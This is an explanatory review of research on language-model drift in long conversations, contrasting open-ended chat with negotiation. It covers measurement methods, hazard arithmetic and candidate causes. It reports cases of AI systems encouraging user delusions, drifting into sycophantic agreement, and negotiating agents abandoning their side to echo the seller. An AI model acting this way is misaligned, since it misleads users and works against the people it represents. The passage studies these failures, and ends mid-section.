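# Drift in language-model behaviour over long conversations: open-ended chat compared with buyer–seller negotiation

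## What drift is, how it is measured, and what makes a conversation open-ended

Drift is a change in a language model's behaviour, over the course of one conversation, away from a stated target. A chatbot drifts if its early replies are sensible but forty messages later it encourages a user's delusions. A purchasing agent drifts if a company asks it to find a cheap hotel room and it ends up recommending the hotel's premium package. Researchers have looked for drift in open-ended conversation, which has no required outcome, and in negotiation, where a buyer and a seller bargain towards a deal and then stop. Both bear on whether a concrete task keeps a model's behaviour on target or merely ends the conversation before much can go wrong.

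A measurement of drift means little unless we know what the behaviour is drifting from. It can drift from the default assistant (the helpful character a model shows when nobody has given it another role), from an assigned role, from the user's goal, or from the behaviour of a second model used as a reference. Studies use different reference points, and some of their apparent disagreements come from that difference alone.

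### How a chat model handles a conversation

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The model retains nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes its requests in the same way. Anthropic now offers, in beta, to store a conversation for a few minutes so that the program sends only the new message, but the reply still depends on the whole conversation.

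So the model generates its thirtieth reply from an input that contains the twenty-nine earlier ones. Developers can also insert replies that the model never wrote, which lets experimenters give the same model any conversation they choose and see how it continues.

The system prompt comes before the dialogue and sets the model's role and rules. It can be very short. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study of negotiating agents, used "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room" as the most minimal version of one role. Some of Anthropic's models also accept a further system instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt.

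A conversation has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the window of the current flagship Claude models as up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application has the model summarise it and continues from the summary alone. This process, called compaction, can lose details. A dialogue of ten or twenty short turns, a common length in experiments on drift, is far below the limit, so missing text does not explain whatever goes wrong there.

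The default assistant comes from both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents such as novels, speeches and forum arguments continue, and predicting them well requires writing as many different characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They give it a script with parts for a user and an Assistant, and let it complete the Assistant's lines. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the real one. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the Assistant's lines are more reliably helpful and accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists methods this may include, such as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against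 a written specification.

Marks and colleagues think of the default assistant as a refined version of one character from a large repertoire that the model learned earlier. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this picture explains. If it is even roughly right, a conversation could in principle lead the model to take on a different character.

### Four changes that share a name

The simplest kind of drift is a fall in the quality of answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) take problems that come with one complete instruction and split them across several messages. A simulated user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes. The target here is the user's goal. Laban and colleagues separate any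 loss into lower aptitude, meaning the best runs go less well, and higher unreliability, meaning a wider gap between the best runs and the worst. A model may still be able to solve the problem, but less reliably.

Loss of a role or of standing instructions is a different matter, and the term "persona drift" is ambiguous here. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a progressive divergence from an assigned role, while Lu and colleagues use it for a slide away from the default assistant. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, one of eight fictional characters that Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assign to their models in *Persistent Personas?*. If Lestat talks like an ordinary helpful chatbot after sixty rounds, the model has drifted under the first definition but returned to normal under the second.

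Drift also includes echoing, Shekkizhar and colleagues' term for when an agent drops its own role and speaks or decides as its partner's role would. These terms need not imply anything about a self inside the machine. In *ContextEcho*, a study of long programming sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) define drift as a change in the observable manner of the replies, relative to replies from matched reference contexts, and make no assumption about an underlying identity.

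Expressed values can shift too. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, study conversations that pull a model between two respectable values, such as self-direction and security. Neither value is wrong, so the experimenter has to set the target. At each turn $t$ they subtract the score for one value from the score for the other to get a balance $A_t$. They summarise a conversation of $T$ turns by the average of $A_t$ over all turns and by the net change $A_T - A_1$. A hypothetical conversation whose balance runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 has an average of 0.8 but a net change of zero, so comparing only the first and last turns would miss the shift.

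The remaining kind of drift is the loss of facts from the context. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test that places twenty project constraints in an 88-turn conversation and then compacts the conversation repeatedly. One constraint, for example, sets a retry limit of seven attempts, where the default is three. The paper calls the resulting loss "context rot". *DiaLong* (2026) is a benchmark that tests recall of earlier information across long dialogues. A model can fail tests like these without any change in its manner or values.

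In practice the kinds of drift overlap. A buyer's agent whose budget has dropped out of a summary will overspend while still sounding like a buyer, and an agent can abandon its role while the full system prompt is still in its context window. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) separates "context drift", the loss or corruption of relevant information, from "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. The distinction is useful, but they measure how far a model's predictions are from those of a reference model, and that distance could grow for either reason.

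"Drift" also has two uses unrelated to conversation length. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces changes in a model's values during post-training, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measures how a chatbot's answers differ from one day to another.

### Free chat and bargaining

An open-ended conversation has no goal and no condition that ends it. The purest example is two copies of a model talking about whatever comes up until the experimenter stops the program. A goal-directed conversation has an outcome that an observer can check, and usually a point when it ends.

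Bargaining has several features besides being goal-directed. In the hotel negotiations of Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer agent has private requirements and a budget, and a hotel agent has rooms to sell and revenue to maximise. Their interests only partly conflict, since a more expensive room with a view may suit both. Each agent's system prompt fixes its role, its objective and a private measure of success. The hotel agent can look up rooms and prices in an inventory, which brings outside information into the conversation. Either agent can call a tool that ends the conversation. Each agent's partner is another model, whereas in ordinary use it would be a person.

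Each of these features might affect drift in a different way. An outcome provides a standard for judging every reply. When interests are opposed, going along with the partner works against the model's own interests. Fixed roles make a departure easy to spot, which could raise the number of failures that researchers detect without raising the number that occur. An end condition limits the number of turns in which a model can fail. Results from a database or a compiler add text that neither party wrote. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that human partners continually steer and correct a model, and that two agents left alone lack this support. These are all hypotheses, and testing any of them would require changing one feature while holding the others constant.

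Few experiments do that. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) stage debates that they regard as open-ended, in contrast to tasks with fixed objectives, but they assign the debaters roles and opposed positions. They also run a version with two neutral discussants to see what the roles contribute. The table compares their design with four others.

| Study | Outcome to reach | Interests | Role given to the model | What ends the dialogue | Partner |
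|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Geiping | none | opposed positions, nothing at stake | supporter or opposer of a claim | 20 turns | a model |
| Lu and colleagues | practical help in coding and writing; none in talk about feelings or philosophy | shared | none | at most 15 turns | a model playing a user |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | many unrelated small tasks, or none | shared | a fictional character | the prepared messages run out, after more than 100 rounds | prepared user messages |
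| Laban and colleagues | one correct answer | shared | none | a correct answer, or no more pieces to reveal | a model playing a user |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | a sale or a booking | partly opposed | customer or seller | a completed deal, or about 12 turns each | a model |

Almost any two rows differ in several columns at once, so a difference in drift between them cannot be attributed to any one column. Comparisons within a study have the same problem. Lu and colleagues compare coding help with therapy-like talk, but the simulated user's character changes along with the topic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier persona experiments in which two models talk to each other, because these mix up the effect of conversation length with the effect of having a model as a partner.

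Luz de Araujo and colleagues call half of their dialogues "goal-oriented", but the label can mislead. These dialogues consist of one request after another, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. Because no overall goal connects the requests, each dialogue resembles a long, open-ended chat more than a negotiation.

### How researchers measure it

The most common way to measure drift is probably with a model judge, a language model that scores replies against a written rubric. Dongre and colleagues use a judge that gives one to five points for how well a reply fits a user's profile and goal, while Ding and colleagues use one that gives zero to three for how much a reply sounds like the default assistant. A rubric can specify exactly what to measure, but the scores carry whatever biases the judging model has.

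Another approach is to ask the model the same questions at several points in the dialogue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full length, and give the model a personality questionnaire at each point. Ding and colleagues similarly question the model in copies of a programming session, and discard each copy afterwards so that the questions cannot affect the session itself.

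Text embeddings can measure drift without a judge. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between lists can serve as a measure of drift. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) uses this distance to compare a model's answer to a question about its persona with the answer it gave before the conversation began. Ko and Geiping use embeddings to plot the path of a whole debate, reply by reply. A change of subject increases these distances as readily as a change of character does, unless the experimenter holds the subject constant or subtracts its effect.

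Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing each token. Lu and colleagues average the activations over replies in the default character, subtract the average over replies in other roles, and treat the difference as a direction. Projecting a new reply's activations onto that direction gives one number for how assistant-like the model's state is. Liscio and colleagues similarly train a simple linear formula to read scores for ten values from activations. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether a shift in any of these numbers shows up in what the model writes.

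KL divergence compares probabilities directly. If $q(y)$ is the probability that the model under test gives to the next token $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that a reference model gives it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero where the two models agree. If the reference splits evenly between "yes" and "no" and the test model leans 90 to 10 towards "yes", it is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Dongre and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the reference and give it the user's original goal. They state that GPT-4.1 is an anchor rather than ground truth, so a large divergence means that the test model differs from a GPT-4.1 that has been given the goal, which may or may not make it worse.

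Finally, a judge can give a yes-or-no verdict. Shekkizhar and colleagues give a judge the complete transcript of a negotiation, and it reports whether an agent left its role and, if so, which agent and in which message this first happened. In a manual review of 150 conversations, the judge and the human annotators agreed 91.1% of the time. The method suits roles with sharp boundaries, such as buyer and seller. However, it counts an agent that slips once and recovers the same as one that never returns to its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues also apply it only to negotiations that ended in a deal.

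### Rate and total

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of failing at each turn, regardless of what came before. The share of dialogues with at least one failure after $n$ turns is then $1 - 0.97^n$, which is about 9% after 3 turns and 78% after 50. The model would therefore seem about nine times as prone to failure in a fifty-turn chat as in a three-turn negotiation, even though its chance of failing at each turn is the same in both.

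Comparing totals can even give the opposite of the true result. If bargaining doubled the risk to 6% a turn, only about 17% of three-turn bargains would fail, and a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that bargaining lowers the risk. Measuring its effect requires comparing the risk per turn, or comparing dialogues after the same number of turns.

Even then, the risk depends on what the study counts. A turn is one message from one party, and a round is one message from each. If either party can fail, a 3% risk per turn becomes nearly 6% per round. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, a single turn may include up to ten calls to the model, with tool use in between, before any message goes out. Ding and colleagues describe one programming session as 1,242 turns or as 9,643 agent steps, so the risk per turn would be almost eight times the risk per step.

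The constant 3% is a simplifying assumption. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, among those that have not yet failed, the hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the idea to chat by studying the round at which a model under pressure first gives up a correct answer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a constant hazard for agents working on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person would need. He later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes hazards that stay nearly flat, spike early, or peak once near the start and again near the end. If the hazard spikes early, keeping a negotiation short gives little protection, because most of the risk comes in the first rounds.

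A hazard can also seem to decline when it does not, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out, because an average over many cases hides the differences between them. Suppose that half of a thousand dialogues have a constant risk of 1% per turn and the other half a constant risk of 5%, so the average risk at the first turn is 3%. By turn 51 nearly all the higher-risk dialogues have failed. The survivors are mostly lower-risk, and their average risk is about 1.5%, though no single dialogue has become safer. In bargaining, easy deals also close early and leave the sample, so the dialogues still running at turn ten are the ones in which the parties have not been able to agree.

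## Explanations of why behaviour shifts as a dialogue grows

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of drift, and several could operate in the same conversation. They lead to different expectations about bargaining. If the amount of text causes drift, a short negotiation should be safer than a long chat, whatever the parties discuss, but it may be no safer if the cause is the model copying its partner.

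### Fading attention to the system prompt

Current chat models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which combine information from the tokens so far. Before the model produces its next token, a head assigns a weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ to each of the $t$ tokens in the conversation and outputs the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j,$$

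where $v_j$ is a list of numbers that the head computes from token $j$. The weights add up to 1, so new messages can gain weight only if older text loses it. A head that spread its weight evenly would put 25% on a 100-token system prompt in a 400-token conversation, and 5% once the conversation reached 2,000 tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that this loss of weight contributes to drift away from the system prompt. They gave each of two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a chat model from Meta, its own instruction, such as always replying in French, and had them talk for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a short program to score the answer. For the French instruction, the score was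 the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its instruction less and less, and the decline was significant within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

They also tracked the total weight on the system prompt, $\pi(t)$, in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations, and plotted it for one attention head. The weight stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's message, whereas even spreading would imply a smooth decline. Their explanation is geometric. Each token's internal representation can be pictured as an arrow, and the arrows for the system prompt point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. Under simplifying assumptions, everything the model writes by itself stays close to that cone, because it is built from weighted sums of arrows already there. The partner's words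 add arrows from outside, so the cone widens and the system prompt's share of the weight falls.

If drift occurs because the system prompt loses attention weight, restoring that weight should reduce the drift. Li and colleagues' split-softmax method raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total remains 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Too strong a boost damages the model's general ability, so they compared remedies at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by the same amount. With split-softmax, the model followed the instruction at least as well as it did when the system prompt was repeated before the partner's messages. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later.

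None of this establishes that fading attention caused the drift. Li and colleagues describe the attention data as showing "merely the co-occurrence" of the two, and strengthening the instruction would probably help regardless of what had weakened it.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly, though in much smaller models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained after $t$ tokens, so any difference must come from the prompts. In trained models the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers, so each doubling of the text removed a third or slightly more of what was left. (Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually shrink about as fast as $1/t$,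 up to logarithmic factors, but the bound is not informative at the lengths in the experiments.) Boosting attention to the prompt by just enough to offset uniform dilution lowered $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer measured of a 160-million-parameter model, while an equal boost to a stretch of text after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to drive the fading inside these models.

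The link to behaviour is weaker. In an eight-turn test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to write a story in French while the user kept asking in English for the next chapter. A boost that grew with the length of the conversation kept more later chapters in French, but so did a constant boost of the same average size. With only 32 conversations per condition, Xiang treats these improvements as trends. Xiang also warns that raw attention weights are a poor measure of influence, because some tokens receive large weights but carry no prompt-specific information. This warning applies to the $\pi(t)$ curves from 2024.

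Later studies confirm that instructions fade, but not quite as they would if dilution were even. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn dialogues in which compliance with just one constraint falls by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. Replacing the constraint midway restores compliance to its initial level, but it then falls faster than before. If dilution were even, the new constraint would start with a small share of the weight and lose it slowly. Perhaps the earlier replies, all written to follow the old constraint, interfere with the new one.

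Placing the instruction next to the reply does not always work either. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a system that re-supplies a standing instruction (begin every reply with the letter r) in the model's input. The model still broke the rule at turn 4, but it complied again at turn 10, when an ordinary system did not.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* has better data. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played an assigned persona, a student with ADHD, in 28-turn chats, and model judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona description three times on a fixed schedule slowed the later decline by 35%, but the final average was still only 13.2. That average covers a stretch with two student replies, one of which came immediately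 after a reminder. If the other reply scored at least 7.6, the reminded reply scored at most about 19, well below the starting average. This estimate is rough because the judges rated the final stretch as a whole, but distance from the instruction probably explains only part of the decline.

Dongre and colleagues dispute a further implication, that drift must keep growing as the text does.

The two versions of the attention account predict different results for bargaining. If only the number of tokens matters, a long printout of a hotel's inventory would weaken the effect of the buyer's system prompt as much as casual chat of the same length. If unfamiliar directions matter, as in the cone model, a seller who keeps to rooms and prices would weaken it less than a chat partner who keeps changing the subject, because the buyer's system prompt is also about rooms and prices. Under both versions,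 open-ended chat drifts most mainly because it goes on longest.

### The model's own replies as precedents

A model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so a reply that departs slightly from the target makes a similar departure more likely next time. For example, if a buyer's agent enthusiastically praises a hotel's excellent value, its later replies are more likely to be those of a buyer who is easy to please.

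*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the claim as an inequality, with the user's goal as the target. Let $U_t$ be the user's messages up to turn $t$ and $A_{t-1}$ the model's replies before that turn. Then, on average,

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t).$$

The model does better without its own replies, because they contain guesses about the task that later messages have overtaken.

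Some of the best evidence comes from arithmetic word problems. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used problems that a user reveals piece by piece, the format in which Laban and colleagues had found large losses in accuracy. Deleting the model's earlier replies from the input recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some failures, a detail the model had invented early on persisted through several turns and made the final answer wrong.

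They found similar errors in ordinary use. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed from its input. A model judge found carry-over of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) by GPT-5.2.

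Huang and colleagues then took the flagged cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier assistant replies with filler of equal length, such as Wikipedia passages. All the problems disappeared. This is only weak evidence against length as the cause, because a false fact cannot carry over from a reply that no longer contains it, and some replies that went wrong once would have come out right on a second attempt anyway. It is more revealing that the original replies came from logs of other ChatGPT conversations, so GPT-5.2 was following precedents it had not written. In one of the filler runs, it also apologised for its "earlier replies", calling them "unrelated garbage text". The text's place in the assistant's turns seems to be what matters.

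Precedent can also keep behaviour stable. Xiang let small models write freely from a prompt. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer tell which detail, phrasing or genre the prompt had contained, but it could still identify the prompt's language with 81–84% accuracy (chance was 50%). The prompt sets the language of the first words, and each later word follows text already in that language. The output therefore stays in that language until something breaks the pattern, even though the model's internal state has largely lost information about the prompt.

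This protection has limits. In a separate set of runs, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* raised the number of scheduled persona reminders from three to five, which should have left more in-character replies in the transcript for later replies to follow. The average decline per scoring interval barely changed, from 2.19 points to 2.12.

If precedent is an important cause, drift should come in steps, with little change until the model first departs from its earlier behaviour and a lasting change afterwards. Open-ended chat has nothing that marks the departure as a mistake. In bargaining, a great deal would depend on the opening, because a buyer that concedes on the first offer or turns down two offers sets a precedent for how it responds later.

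A human user also affects which precedents later replies follow. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a loop in which each reply contains guesses about what the user wants, the guesses stay in the conversation, and later replies build on them. The user's reactions correct the guesses the user dislikes and leave the rest in place. The system appears to the user to become steadily more perceptive. The account is conceptual, with no measurement of the loop's strength, but it explains why a user might not notice drift or might welcome it.

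### Pull from the partner

A conversation partner can change a model's behaviour in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the partner. Training on human ratings favours replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. The other is imitation, which can occur without sycophancy because any text in the input makes similar text more likely.

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues found what looks like imitation. They tested whether one copy of LLaMA2 would follow an instruction given only to its conversation partner, such as to respond with lots of joy. The copy gradually took on the partner's instruction as it lost its own. They also ran the main test with no instruction for the partner, and concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the original drift. Imitation may therefore determine which behaviour a model drifts towards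 without causing the drift to begin.

The value study by Liscio and colleagues deals with opinions rather than manner. Another model played a user who talked with an assistant for ten turns about a dilemma, such as personal freedom against social expectations. When nobody pushed them, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction over security and towards universalism (concern for others' welfare) over power, judging by the balance of value scores read from their activations.

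User pressure had a consistent effect across all six combinations of assistant and value pair. The assistant's net change was more favourable to a value when the user pushed for it than when the user pushed for its opposite.

The shape of the change was less consistent. Only Qwen3-14B, on self-direction against security, began with a strong lean and then settled at a milder one, nearer to the user's. Most of that shift occurred regardless of what the user wanted. The model's lean towards self-direction fell by 1.18 when the user argued for security, by 0.87 when the user had no instruction to push either way, and by 0.70 when the user argued for self-direction. On the same value pair, the two Llama models ended slightly further towards self-direction than they began, even when the user argued for security.

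Liscio and colleagues also steered the assistant towards one value while the user pushed for the other. Neither role won systematically, but the side pushing towards the model's existing preference prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. The effect of steering by system prompt could also wear off almost at once. In one condition, Qwen3-14B's balance fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards, as soon as the simulated user began to write its own messages. Slow dilution of the system prompt is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

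The formula that produces these scores is moderately accurate, but nobody has checked it against human readings of the conversations, and real users may push less steadily than a model instructed to push. The study also doesn't show whether the model is seeking agreement or imitating the user, because a user who argues for security both wants agreement and fills the input with talk of security.

In free chat, the pull toward agreement and the pull toward imitation would usually both look like growing rapport. Bargaining might make them easier to tell apart, because an agreement-seeking buyer would concede on price, while an imitating buyer would start to sound like a seller and, at the extreme, echo the seller's role. Both are more harmful to the buyer when the two sides have opposed interests, but this protects the buyer only if the model takes the harm into account when it writes its next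 reply.

### Amplification between similar models

When a model talks to a copy of itself, its partner's messages and its own earlier messages push its behaviour in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* uses this to explain why two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, often end up talking rapturously about consciousness and spiritual bliss. The essay proposes that training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious made its character "kind of a hippie", with a leaning towards such subjects that is too slight to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. When two copies talk, each responds to the leaning in the other's messages and adds a little of its own. With no outside material to interrupt them, the effect builds up over hundreds of exchanges.

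The essay relies mainly on an analogy with images. People asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, fed the result back in, and repeated this many times. Each copy differed slightly from the last, but the differences accumulated in one direction until the image became a grotesque caricature of the original.

The explanation depends on whether each reply strengthens or weakens the tendency. Over a hundred messages, a 2% increase per message would multiply it about sevenfold, while a 2% decrease would reduce it to about an eighth. The image experiment gives no reason to think that conversation strengthens the tendency, and the essay identifies the tendency only in hindsight, from where the conversations went. The essay calls the idea "just a theory".

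This explanation can at least be tested. If partners only shift toward each other's behaviour, two different models should end up somewhere between their starting points, whereas if similar partners amplify each other, two copies of the same model should both end up beyond where either began. An experimenter could pair a model with a copy of itself and with a different model, keeping the opening and the number of turns the same, and compare the results.

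A buyer and a seller built on the same model have instructions that push the price in opposite directions, so a shift by one meets resistance from the other. But nothing in the task opposes the courtesy, enthusiasm or eagerness to conclude that both acquired in training. Amplification therefore predicts that the price will stay contested while the tone grows steadily warmer, unless the warmth begins to affect the price.

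### Training on short conversations

None of these mechanisms explains why a few thousand words are enough to change a model's behaviour at all. Kenneth Li, who led the attention study, offered an answer in *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots*, a 2024 essay in The Gradient. Li argues that people keep their persona after eight rounds of conversation because their purposes come first and their words serve those purposes. In Li's view, a language model is first a fluent generator of English, and its persona is "merely a thin added layer".

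The essay traces this to how developers build chatbots. A system prompt does not reliably select one persona from the many that a model learns in pretraining. The format that separates the system prompt from users' messages is arbitrary, and it first appears in the training data during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage that uses far less data than pretraining. In its original form, RLHF also treats each reply as a complete episode with its own reward, so it does not reward a model for staying in character over many replies.

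Li and colleagues also call this mismatch between training and use the fundamental cause of drift, but they did not test it by comparing models with and without training on long dialogues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a result by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who trained models over whole conversations, rewarded them for consistency with a persona, and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. The result is encouraging as a remedy, but as evidence about the cause it has the same weakness as split-softmax, since practice at staying in character might reduce drift whatever its cause.

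Xiang also found, unexpectedly, that in layers beyond the first few, the prompt's influence faded faster in trained networks than in networks with random parameters, where $\alpha$ was only about 0.2–0.5. Pretraining therefore seems to speed up the fading. The trained models had no training on dialogue, and Xiang suggests that the influence of system prompts may fade at a different rate in models that do.

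The essay is also two years old. It uses the original form of training from human feedback as its example and explicitly leaves out later advances. But the four models in the ADHD study are from 2026 and still drifted, so whatever training they received has not solved the problem.

The Gradient essay uses bargaining only as an analogy. A chatbot can plan a better trip over several rounds than in one, just as repeated offers let parties exchange the information that matters and reach better outcomes than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The analogy supports having long conversations with a purpose, but it doesn't address whether bargaining keeps a model in its role. The essay also doesn't suggest that writing a goal into the system prompt would supply the missing purpose. Li's own proposal, Dialogue Action Tokens, adds a small planning component that reads the state of the conversation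 at each round and inserts a few tokens to steer the reply. The system's purpose comes from training, in which the planner learns by reinforcement to reach goals in simulated social situations. The planner raised the model's scores in those situations above GPT-4's.

If training has fixed the default character only loosely, drift should be worst in situations that training rarely covered, such as an endless conversation with another model. Haggling on someone's behalf may be another. Post-training rewards a model for helping whoever is writing to it, and in a negotiation the party writing to the buyer's agent is the seller. The default character's tendency to help the seller would then conflict with the assigned role of bargaining for the buyer.

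### What a task could counteract

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests, without testing it, that models may drift less in task-oriented conversations because the partner's requests keep bringing goal-related cues back into the text. Bargaining could plausibly work this way, since every offer names the goods and a price just before the model replies. *Instruction Capacity* reports that when many requirements have accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%, so the position of a reminder matters.

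However, an offer repeats only the public part of the agent's goal. A hotel's message offering a room at $180 a night indicates that the conversation is about rooms and prices, but it doesn't include the customer's spending limit or the fact that the buyer's agent works for the customer. Fading attention could therefore leave the agent on topic but more likely to lose track of which side it represents, unless something else in the conversation, such as a running note of the budget, repeats the private part too.

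Outside information should help against some precedents set earlier in the conversation. An agent that has misremembered a room rate can correct it the next time it checks the inventory. But checking a database won't reveal that an earlier concession was unnecessary, because a bad price is still a valid deal. The two models should amplify each other's behaviour less where their roles are opposed, but continue to amplify the tendencies they share.

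Of the causes of drift, a task does least to prevent imitation of the partner. The seller's offers remind a buyer's agent of its goal, but they are written from the seller's side, so they also give the agent a steady supply of seller's language to copy. A task in the prompt also does not change the model's training, so the model's character remains loosely fixed.

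## Mathematical models: whether drift keeps growing or levels off

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift reaches a certain level and then fluctuates around it, and that reminders of the goal can lower that level. If fading attention or accumulating precedents cause drift, one would instead expect it to get worse for as long as a conversation lasts. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a very different model, in which a chatbot can give several acceptable replies and then suddenly start giving bad ones.

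### A resting level

Dongre and colleagues write $D_t$ for the test model's KL divergence at turn $t$ from their reference, GPT-4.1 with the user's goal in its input. They suppose that

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g$ is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is random variation no larger than some $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder. The resting level $D^*$ is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes from turn to turn,

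$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise},$$

which gives $D^* = -a/b$.

In an invented case with $a = 10$, $b = -0.5$ and no noise, a divergence that starts at 10 increases by $10 - 5 = 5$ in the first turn, to 15. It then rises to 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20. A reminder that subtracts 1 from the change at every turn reduces $a$ to 9 and the resting level to 18. A single reminder has no lasting effect. If it lowers the divergence by 4, the reduction shrinks to 2 after one turn and 1 after two.

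Each turn multiplies the gap between the divergence and its resting level $D^*$ by $1 + b$, so whether the divergence settles depends on $b$. If $b$ is between −1 and 0, the gap shrinks steadily. If $b$ is between −2 and −1, the divergence overshoots $D^*$ every turn, but by less each time. If $b$ is below −2, the overshoots grow, and if $b$ is positive, the divergence moves away from $D^*$.

Dongre and colleagues write that the divergence converges if $g$ is monotone (always rising or always falling) and the noise is bounded. This condition is too weak, because $g(D) = 0.1D$ is monotone and makes the divergence grow by 10% a turn forever. Their proof sketch avoids the problem by assuming that the gap shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 at each turn, but that is what they need to prove. The mathematics therefore describes what levelling off would look like, and evidence that it happens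 has to come from the data.

The bound they derive also has an error. Write $G_t$ for the size of the gap between the divergence and its resting level at turn $t$, and $\bar\delta$ for the average correction. In their bound, $G_t$ is at most

$$\lambda^t G_0 + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda}.$$

They use the case $\bar\delta > \epsilon$ to argue that strong enough reminders lower the resting level. But in that case the last term of the formula is negative and the term before it shrinks to zero, so the formula eventually puts a negative upper limit on a distance, which is impossible. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$, $\bar\delta = 2$ and an initial gap of 4, this happens at the second turn. The error can probably be fixed by having a steady correction move $D^*$ itself, as in the invented case, and leaving the allowance for noise at $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$. A reminder then helps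 even if it doesn't exceed the noise.

### The rewriting task and the simulated customers

The first experiment was an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to summarise a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100–200 words. From the second turn, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a slightly more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote. The original rules remained the target, so a model that gave the anecdote counted as drifting. Some runs included reminders at turns 3 and 6.

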